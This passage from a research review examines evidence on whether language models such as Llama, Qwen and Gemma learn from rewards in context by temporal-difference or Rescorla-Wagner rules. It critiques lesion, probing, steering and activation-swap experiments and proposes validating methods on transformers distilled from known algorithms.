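The drop in Q-learning's fit adds little evidence beyond the drop in points, since any damage that makes play more random will worsen the fit of a model that describes a good learner. A more specific prediction is that, without prediction errors, Llama should stop learning from new outcomes but keep its existing preferences. The control is also weak, because the researchers chose the control feature only for its low correlation with the prediction error. If that feature was rarely active, switching it off would do little, whatever it represented. A better control would be an equally active feature that tracks something else about the game.

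The study compared temporal-difference learning with these rivals:

| Rival | Compared with behavior | Compared with features |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted learner | Two-step task | Two-step and grid tasks |
| Repeating frequent choices | Two-step task | No |
| Copying the most rewarding past episode | Two-step and grid tasks | Grid task |
| Counting transitions, with a surprise signal | No | Word task |
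| Planner | No | No |
| Bayesian learner | No | No |

The Q-learning model fits Llama's choices better than the short-sighted learner does, which mainly shows that Llama's first choices depend on points it receives later. A planner's first choices would also depend on those points. Because this task lacks the rare transitions of the original, a planner and a Q-learner come to prefer the same route.

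The repetition model had a loss of 5,745, which is worse than chance. If the strength of repetition had been adjustable, the fit could have set it to zero and matched chance. The researchers therefore seem to have ruled out only one rigid form of repetition. For future work, they suggest adding a repetition tendency to the Q-learning model.

Demircan and colleagues put the most effort into testing the copying rule, which a reviewer had proposed. In the two-step task, Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than the copying rule did. In a 7-by-7 grid where each episode began in a random place, the copying rule predicted at chance level, while Llama still learned to predict the agents' moves. They concluded that Llama was "indeed doing TD learning". But they did not test a player that remembers where the goal is and heads toward it, and such a player would also cope with new starting places.

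A general reward signal could well give the same lesion result. Llama can't find the best route without knowing how many points each route paid, so removing that information would hurt performance and make its choices less like Q-learning's. A signal of surprise is also possible, since Llama may use it to decide which parts of the record matter. The signals differ in a game where a win is worth 1 and the value is the expected chance of winning:

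| Event | Reward | Prediction error | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win when the value is 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | 0.11 |
| Win when the value is 0.1 | 1 | +0.9 | 2.30 |
| Loss when the value is 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 2.30 |
| Loss when the value is 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.11 |

Switching off any of these kinds of signal could make play worse. The researchers compared temporal-difference errors with surprise only in the word task and only by correlation, which was much higher for the errors (0.60 against 0.18). They did not switch off a surprise feature to see whether the effect was different.

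Other work makes a general reward signal plausible. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), the language model Qwen3-32B made repeated attempts at creative writing and saw a score for each one. Of its 2,048 attention heads, 249 attended significantly more to high-scoring attempts and 348 to low-scoring ones. Chance alone would produce about 100 such heads in total. Xu and colleagues' probes suggest that models also track how likely they are to succeed on mathematics problems, where they aren't learning from rewards.

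### Replications and later interventions

In the 2025 version of their paper, Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses with Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Both models had features that correlated with temporal-difference errors about as strongly as Llama's. But they played the two-step task worse than Llama, so having such features is not enough for good play. The researchers did not report lesions in either model, so their evidence that the features play a causal role comes only from Llama.

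*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used the same method on a game in which players combine elements, such as water and fire, to discover new ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, one autoencoder feature correlated at 0.73 with uncertainty, a measure of how rarely the player had used an element. Another correlated at 0.55 with empowerment, a measure of how many further discoveries an element is likely to allow.

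Switching off the empowerment feature reduced the weight of empowerment in the model's choices, as expected from its label. But switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, leaving too few valid ones to analyze. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model needs this early-layer feature to understand the task and its history. If so, the feature does much more than represent uncertainty. A milder loss of that understanding would look like a specific loss of learning.

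Other researchers have pushed activations along a direction instead of removing a feature, with mixed results. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing along a direction associated with incentives weakly shifted models' preferences in strategic games. In both Qwen models tested, random pushes of the same size had almost no effect. Okcu and colleagues found that targeted pushes in their maze task produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same share as random pushes. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a game-playing model whose activations clearly show whether X or O is to move. Pushing along the direction that distinguishes the two players never switched the model's output from one player's moves to the other's, though very large random pushes did disrupt the output. None of these experiments tested a value learned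 from rewards.

### Values that a model represents but doesn't follow

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's choices disagree with a value that a probe can read. They studied two Qwen 2.5 models and gpt-oss-20b. In the main task, the model moves through a 5-by-5 grid toward a goal. It sees only the cells next to it, but the prompt also lists everything it has already discovered.

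The value of a move is minus the length of the shortest remaining path to the goal, so shorter paths have higher values. The researchers calculated it on the map discovered so far, treating unknown cells as free. They trained a linear probe to predict the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt.

The probe ranked the best move first while the model preferred a worse one in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2% of states. In a simulated online shop, where each product's value was estimated by letting the model continue from it 40 times, the figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%.

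This is strong evidence that accurate decoding doesn't establish use. It is less certain that the models had calculated the values themselves. The discovered map could also be decoded from the activations, with about 97% of cells correct, so a trained probe might combine facts about the map that the model never combines. The probe did handle detours around obstacles, which a simple distance measure gets wrong, so it wasn't relying on such a measure.

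The researchers then tried to make the models' choices follow the decoded values. They pushed the activations along the probe's direction and measured the change in the log-odds of the better move. Pushes calibrated to produce a given change in the probe's reading had little effect. Larger pushes in the same direction worked in some layers, but not consistently.

Their second method, Natural Value Transport, starts from real changes in value. In the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked. They then fitted a linear map from the difference in the probe's readings to the difference in activations. Pushing along the resulting directions shifted preferences more consistently, mainly in later layers. Neither random pushes of the same size nor pushes from a scrambled version of the map had this pattern of effects.

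The two directions can differ, for example, when one activation equals the value plus some background signal and another equals the background signal alone. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, which cancels the background. But when the value changes naturally, only the first activation changes. Pushing along the probe's direction raises the first and lowers the second, which a change in the value would never do.

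The researchers also let the probe choose a move during play and used the natural direction to push the model toward it. On 100 new maps, the smallest model's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, and the other two models' rates rose from 58% to 64% and from 59% to 68%. They replaced impossible moves with the probe's best valid move, which may account for part of these gains.

The study can't test for a learning rate or reward prediction error because its values come from a map in the prompt, not from rewards. A second limit is that marking a cell as blocked changes more than the values of the moves. The natural direction might carry the information "this way is blocked", which would also steer the model away from a bad move. Luo, Pan and colleagues accept that value may not be the only thing that changes.

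### Swapping values between games

A stronger test would copy the supposed value from one game into another and check whether the choices shift by the amount the fitted model predicts. This is a form of activation patching, which *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) defines as replacing part of one run's internal activity with the corresponding part from another run.

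Suppose the Rescorla-Wagner model fits a language model's choices with an inverse temperature of 5. The test would work as follows:

1. Find the direction that represents machine A's value, using a separate set of games.
2. Choose a recipient game in which the fitted values are 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B. The model should choose A with probability 0.38.
3. Choose a donor game in which the values are 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B. The model should choose A with probability 0.27.
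4. Run the recipient game, but replace the part of its activations along A's direction with the part from the donor game.
5. Read the new probability of choosing A.

The donor game has a higher value for A but a weaker preference for it, so the result depends on what the researchers have copied:

| What the copied activity represents | Predicted probability of A |
|---|---|
| The value of A | 0.73 |
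| The preference for A over B | 0.27 |
| Nothing that affects the choice | 0.38 |

The size of the shift matters as well as its direction. Raising A's value by 0.30 should raise the log-odds of choosing A by 5 × 0.30 = 1.5, and the same factor of 5 should hold for values copied from other donors. If the shifts are only half as large, the network may hold the value in several places, or the edited direction may capture only part of it. If the log-odds don't change, the researchers may have edited the wrong layer. The copied value comes from a real game, so it is less likely to put the network in an abnormal state. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that overly strong pushes work badly because they take the activations outside their normal range.

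Researchers can also choose donor games for which the learning rules make different predictions. In the earlier example of reordered rewards, the constant-rate learner ended with a value of 0.37 or 0.63, depending on the order. Swapping these values should change the log-odds by 1.3, but the swap should have no effect for a Bayesian learner that assumes a fixed win rate.

A limited literature search found no study that ran this test on a task where a language model learns from rewards. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar swap for questions about cause and effect. Exchanging a single decoded quantity between prompts had no detectable effect, although the test may have been too small to find one. The researchers then replaced the whole state of a Qwen model's last token in the final block with the state from another prompt. Such a late and large swap can carry over the other prompt's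 answer, so it can't show which variable matters.

A successful value swap wouldn't show how the network updates its values, because both of the Rescorla-Wagner programs described earlier would pass. To tell the programs apart, researchers could change A's value from 0.40 to 0.70 and let the game continue. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and A wins its next play. A network that updates a stored value should then have a value of 0.76 for A, compared with 0.52 without the edit. A network that recalculates the value from the record should still get 0.52, because the edit doesn't change the record. Li and colleagues' coin-toss experiment suggests that Llama 3.1 8B would behave more like the network that recalculates.

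If the edit carries over, the researchers can next test the supposed prediction error. Raising A's value by 0.30 should lower the error after the win from 0.60 to 0.30, whereas a signal that only detects reward would not change. The researchers could then keep the edited value but hold the error signal at 0.60. If the network really adds a fifth of that signal to the stored value, A should end at 0.82 instead of 0.76.

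## Transformers trained to run a known algorithm

Researchers can't check whether their methods identify the right algorithm in a language model, because nobody knows which one it runs. They could first try the methods on a transformer trained to imitate a known learner. They would have it play the usual games, fit the usual models to its choices, and see whether the fit identifies that learner. The hand-written agents for the two-step task also run known algorithms, but they aren't neural networks, and nobody chose the rule that meta-trained networks learn.

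Distillation trains a network to reproduce another system's outputs, but it doesn't specify how the network should compute them. The two Rescorla-Wagner programs described earlier would generate the same training data, so a transformer couldn't learn from that data to run one rather than the other. If the training works, researchers know which rule the transformer's choices follow, but they still have to look inside it to find the steps that produce those choices.

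### What a full validation study would involve

A full study would go roughly as follows:

1. Choose several source algorithms, such as the Rescorla-Wagner model, a Bayesian learner and a habit of repeating choices. Include at least one that will not be among the fitted models.
2. For each source, train perhaps 20 transformers that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data.
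3. Check on new histories that each transformer's choice probabilities match those of its source.
4. Have the transformers play ordinary slot-machine games, and give the choices to someone who doesn't know the sources and fits the standard models.
5. Count the right and wrong identifications.
6. Repeat the test with games designed to separate the models.
7. Probe the transformers for the variables of the source and its rivals, then change those variables and watch the choices.

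Without the third step, an identification that seems wrong might correctly describe a badly trained transformer. The new histories should include some from the transformer's own play. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* that a transformer usually trains on histories produced by some other player but then has to continue from its own choices. To address this, they mix the transformer's own histories into the later training data.

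The fifth step might produce a table like this one, which uses invented numbers. The last source, a player that leaves a machine after six losses in a row, is not among the fitted models.

| Source algorithm | Fit names Rescorla-Wagner | Fit names Bayesian | Fit names repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Bayesian learner | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| Repetition habit | 3 | 0 | 17 |
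| Loss counter | 14 | 1 | 5 |

The fit correctly classifies 90% of the transformers trained on the Rescorla-Wagner model. But of the 44 transformers it classifies as Rescorla-Wagner, only 18 (41%) were trained on that model. The second percentage matters more for a language model, because researchers know the fit's label but not whether it is correct.

A limited literature search found no published study that runs this whole loop with cognitive models, though researchers have run parts of it with simulated players. *auto-psych* (2026) tests an automated search for cognitive models by removing one model from the starting set, simulating choices from it, and running the search on those choices. The best model found this way matched the removed model more closely than any model left in the set did. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system that tries to infer the structure of an unknown reinforcement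 learner from its choices in slot-machine games. The system runs the experiments for which its candidate models' predictions differ most.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, simulated reinforcement learners and Bayesian learners, then fitted both cognitive models and very small networks to their choices. The networks predicted the choices as well as the true model did, and the best network had as many internal variables as the true model. In a validation study, such a network could help detect that none of the listed models produced the choices, because it should then predict them better than any of those models. But this requires a lot of data. With real animals, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to beat the cognitive models, unless the study pooled data across subjects.

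### Agentic In-Context Learning

In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) come closest to a full validation study. They call a setting "Agentic In-Context Learning" when a model with fixed weights acts, receives the result and uses it to choose its next action. They describe any such learner by its state (what it has learned so far), its update rule and its decision rule.

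They distilled small six-layer transformers from three algorithms:

- **A Bayesian planner** had to identify one of four hidden targets. Before answering, it could pay to use any of six tools, each of which gave a noisy clue. Its state includes the probability of each target, and it plans ahead to decide whether another clue is worth the cost.
- **The UCB rule** described earlier played a game with four slot machines. Its state is the number of plays and the total reward for each machine.
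- **Q-learning** moved among five states with three actions in each. Its state is a table of 15 action values, which it updated with a learning rate of 0.2.

The transformers learned to predict the source algorithm's actions from only the information the algorithm had received, without access to its state. Wu and colleagues trained five networks per algorithm, each with a different random seed, and scored them in four ways.

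The first score is the total variation distance between the network's choice probabilities and the source's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The second is the error of a linear probe that estimates the source's state from the network's activations. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The third tests whether the network updates its state as the source does. The researchers applied the source's update rule to the state decoded before a new observation and compared the result with the state decoded afterward. The fourth is the first score measured on longer games than any in training.

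| Score (lower is better) | Bayesian planner | UCB | Q-learning | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between choices | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.41–0.76 |
| Error in decoded state | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Error in update | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.22–0.69 |
| Distance in longer games | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.067 | 0.48–0.73 |

The networks learned to choose like their sources, and their activations contain the sources' states. Swapping the feedback between histories raised the errors in the decoded states and updates to between 0.70 and 1.15, so the probes depended on what happened in each game.

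The update score adds less evidence than it seems to, because if a probe recovers the correct state before and after an observation, those states will obey the source's update rule however the network computed them. A network that recounted every win from the record before each choice would score as well as one that kept a running count. The score is also lenient. Untrained networks had an error of only 0.22 on the Q-learning update, even though their states were nearly undecodable.

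Results from longer games hint at the steps the networks use. When the number of transitions doubled from 16 to 32, the distance for Q-learning rose by 0.051. It rose by 0.010 for UCB when the number of plays doubled, and by 0.013 for the Bayesian planner in its longer games. Wu and colleagues had reason to expect this larger rise for Q-learning. UCB's counts and the planner's log-odds are both sums over the record, so a transformer can compute them in parallel in a few layers. Each Q-learning update may depend on earlier ones, so the researchers' general construction for Q-learning needs more layers for longer games. The distilled network's six layers are too few for 16 updates at one per layer, so it probably used a shortcut that works less well in longer games. The researchers do not claim to have identified how the network implements Q-learning.

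### The same state with opposite decisions

In distillation, networks that matched the source's choices also matched its states. This no longer held when Wu and colleagues trained networks on the hidden-target task with rewards instead of a source to imitate. Some networks received a reward only for the final answer, reduced for the clues they used. Others received a score after each step for immediate progress.

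The researchers then tested both groups on 1,024 histories where the Bayesian planner and the knowledge gradient choose different actions. The knowledge gradient is a short-sighted rule that values a clue as if the player had to answer right after seeing it.

| Training reward | Chose like the planner | Chose like the short-sighted rule | Error in decoded state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 88.7% | 8.1% | 0.021 |
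| Immediate progress | 11.4% | 86.5% | 0.024 |

A probe recovers the targets' probabilities about equally well from both groups of networks, but the two groups use them to make opposite decisions. So decoding a source's state from a network doesn't show that the network shares the source's decision rule. Decoding each slot machine's value from a language model wouldn't show whether the model picks the machine with the highest value, explores or does something else.

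Wu and colleagues also measured how far each network's choices were from those of five candidate rules, using 4,096 histories selected because the original four candidates disagreed on them. The network distilled from the Bayesian planner was closest to that planner, at a distance of 0.018, followed by a planner that looks only two clues ahead, at 0.075. The closest rule was therefore the network's actual source, which provides one row of the validation table. But all five candidates update their beliefs in the same Bayesian way, so the test compared only decision rules, not learning rules. Wu and colleagues report no such comparison for the networks distilled from UCB or Q-learning, and they did not fit a Rescorla-Wagner model to any of the networks.

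The results also show why a validation study needs several seeds. A later experiment varied how much credit an action received for later progress. At one setting, the five networks differed only in their random seeds, yet three were closest to the full planner and two to the planner that looks two clues ahead.

### What the proofs add

Theorists have shown that transformers can carry out many standard learning algorithms. In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, first released in 2023, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) proved that transformers can approximate Thompson sampling, LinUCB (a version of UCB for options described by features) and UCB-VI (a planning method for tasks with several states). They also proved that a transformer trained on an expert algorithm's actions will learn to imitate that algorithm, given enough data and a network able to express it.

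That guarantee covers choice probabilities, not the steps that produce them, and even the transformers in the proofs don't follow the textbook steps. LinUCB has to solve a regression problem, which a textbook program can do exactly with matrix algebra. The transformer that Lin and colleagues constructed instead approaches the solution by repeated small corrections, a method called accelerated gradient descent. Whether this counts as running LinUCB depends on whether the name specifies how the regression is solved.

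Two papers from 2026 describe constructions closer to the Rescorla-Wagner model. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, construct a single attention layer that performs a SARSA update. SARSA resembles Q-learning but uses the value of the next action the player took, not the best one available. The prompt contains the current values and a list of recent transitions. The attention score between the values and a transition equals that transition's prediction error, or a fixed multiple of it, and the layer adds a fraction of the error to the value of the action taken.

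With one trial and no next state, this is the Rescorla-Wagner update. If machine A has a value of 0.6 and loses, the attention score is −0.6, and at a learning rate of 0.2 the layer outputs 0.48. But with two losses in the prompt, the layer computes both errors from the same starting value and averages them, so it still outputs 0.48. The Rescorla-Wagner model would reach 0.384. The layer can learn trial by trial only if something outside it feeds the new value back in.

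Liang and Lai also give a construction for actor-critic learning, in which one part learns values and another uses the prediction errors to adjust the choices. They prove that training reaches these solutions if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. In their experiments, the trained networks had the predicted structure. But they trained the networks on the values that SARSA would compute, and these values reveal far more about the algorithm than its choices do.

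In *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026), a two-layer transformer performs a soft version of Q-learning. The first layer averages the values of the possible next actions, giving more weight to higher ones, and the second computes the update. As a temperature setting approaches zero, the average approaches the highest value, which is what ordinary Q-learning uses. Mo and colleagues trained the network only on the final update, and the predicted structure still emerged, including the step that compares actions. However, they had fixed which parts of the prompt each token could attend to, so that each transition had access only to its own next actions. They also found that, in the worst case they analyze, halving the temperature to get closer to true Q-learning multiplies the number of training steps by 32.

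Neither paper shows that a pretrained language model performs these updates. Proofs of this kind show that a transformer can run a given algorithm, but they exist for too many algorithms to be evidence that a model uses any particular one. For example, a theorem by Wu and colleagues covers suitably smoothed versions of UCB, Thompson sampling, SARSA and Q-learning.

The constructions are more useful as test subjects. A distilled network has known behavior, but a network with hand-set weights also has a known mechanism. Researchers looking for prediction errors in a language model could first test their method on the SARSA construction, where the errors are in the attention scores. A method that examined only the activations between layers might miss them.

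### Other routes to the same choices

A distilled network may not even keep its source's behavior. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on the complete learning histories of reinforcement-learning algorithms. With their weights fixed, the transformers could learn new tasks from less experience than their sources needed. Many of those sources learned by changing the weights of a network, so the transformers could not have been copying their steps. By contrast, *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports that transformers trained this way tend to reproduce their source's inefficient behavior. A validation study would have to measure whether the transformer kept its source's behavior.

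The transformer's steps may also match none of the algorithms the researchers considered. In *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025), a meta-trained transformer relied on intermediate results stored with its memories rather than on standard model-free learning or model-based planning.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) gives some evidence that separate training runs can find similar solutions. Otherwise, identifying the algorithm in one network would tell us little about the next. Schiffman trained three small transformers to predict a sequence of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The networks' weights were almost unrelated, but in each network, 3 of the 64 dimensions of activity were enough to do the task, and removing them reduced accuracy to chance. These three-dimensional "cores" pointed in nearly perpendicular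 directions in different networks, yet after a change of coordinates they carried almost the same information, with correlations near 0.99.

Transformers with a shared core may still follow different steps, though. An ideal predictor for this task needs the probabilities of four symbols, which add up to one, so three numbers are enough. Any accurate network has to represent that information in some form. Similarly, transformers running the two Rescorla-Wagner programs could share a core that contains the machines' values, even though one stores the values and the other recomputes them.

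In Schiffman's second task, addition that wraps around like hours on a clock, all three networks learned to add by rotation but used different sets of rotations. The networks of Li, Guo and Andreas, described earlier, differed more, splitting between two algorithms for tracking objects. Independently trained networks can therefore converge, but researchers have to check this for each task. Schiffman also accepts that showing a set of dimensions to be necessary, sufficient and controllable is "an incomplete vocabulary for describing mechanism".

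### From small transformers to language models

Large models do share some mechanisms. Schiffman examined six language models, from GPT-2 Small to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, and found that a single direction in each model's activations largely controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. In one example, reversing the activity along that direction cut the probability of "is" after "The key next to the cabinets" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. But almost every sentence in a model's training text involves grammar, while records of slot-machine games are presumably rare, so training puts much less pressure on language models to converge on one way of learning from reward.

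Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on a text version of the hidden-target task. The version distilled from the Bayesian planner was again closest to that planner, but by much less than the small transformer's gap of 0.057. Its average distance was 0.082 from the Bayesian planner and 0.089 from the planner that looks two clues ahead. With new wordings, the distances were 0.104 and 0.123. The researchers caution that these averages don't show whether the Bayesian planner was the closest candidate in every training run. For this model, they compared only choices and did not probe for the planner's state.

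The algorithm would be even harder to identify in an untuned language model. A small transformer receives each outcome in a fixed format, but Li and colleagues found that a line break in the prompt can change how much weight a language model gives new coin tosses. A language model might also switch procedures when the wording changes, or use one that isn't on the researchers' list.

Even a reliable table of identifications would not transfer directly to language models, because its percentages depend on how common each algorithm is, and nobody knows those proportions for language models. The invented table has equal numbers of transformers from each source, and 41% of those that the fit called Rescorla-Wagner had learned from that model. If Bayesian learners were four times as common as each of the others, the figure would fall to 25%.

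If behavioral fits often identify the wrong algorithm for small transformers that imitate their source algorithms almost perfectly, researchers have little reason to trust such fits for a language model playing the same game. If the fits are usually right, this shows that the game can distinguish those algorithms when a transformer's choices follow one of them, but researchers would still need evidence that the language model's choices do.

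Fine-tuned language models could help connect the two cases. Researchers could train one copy of an open model to imitate the Rescorla-Wagner model and another to imitate a Bayesian learner, then run the whole validation study on the copies. They could then apply the probes and value swaps that worked on the copies to the original model. If a swap shifted the original's choices by the predicted amount, that would be direct evidence that the original uses a similar value. If the swaps had no effect, the original might represent the value differently, since fine-tuning could have created the variable found in the copies.
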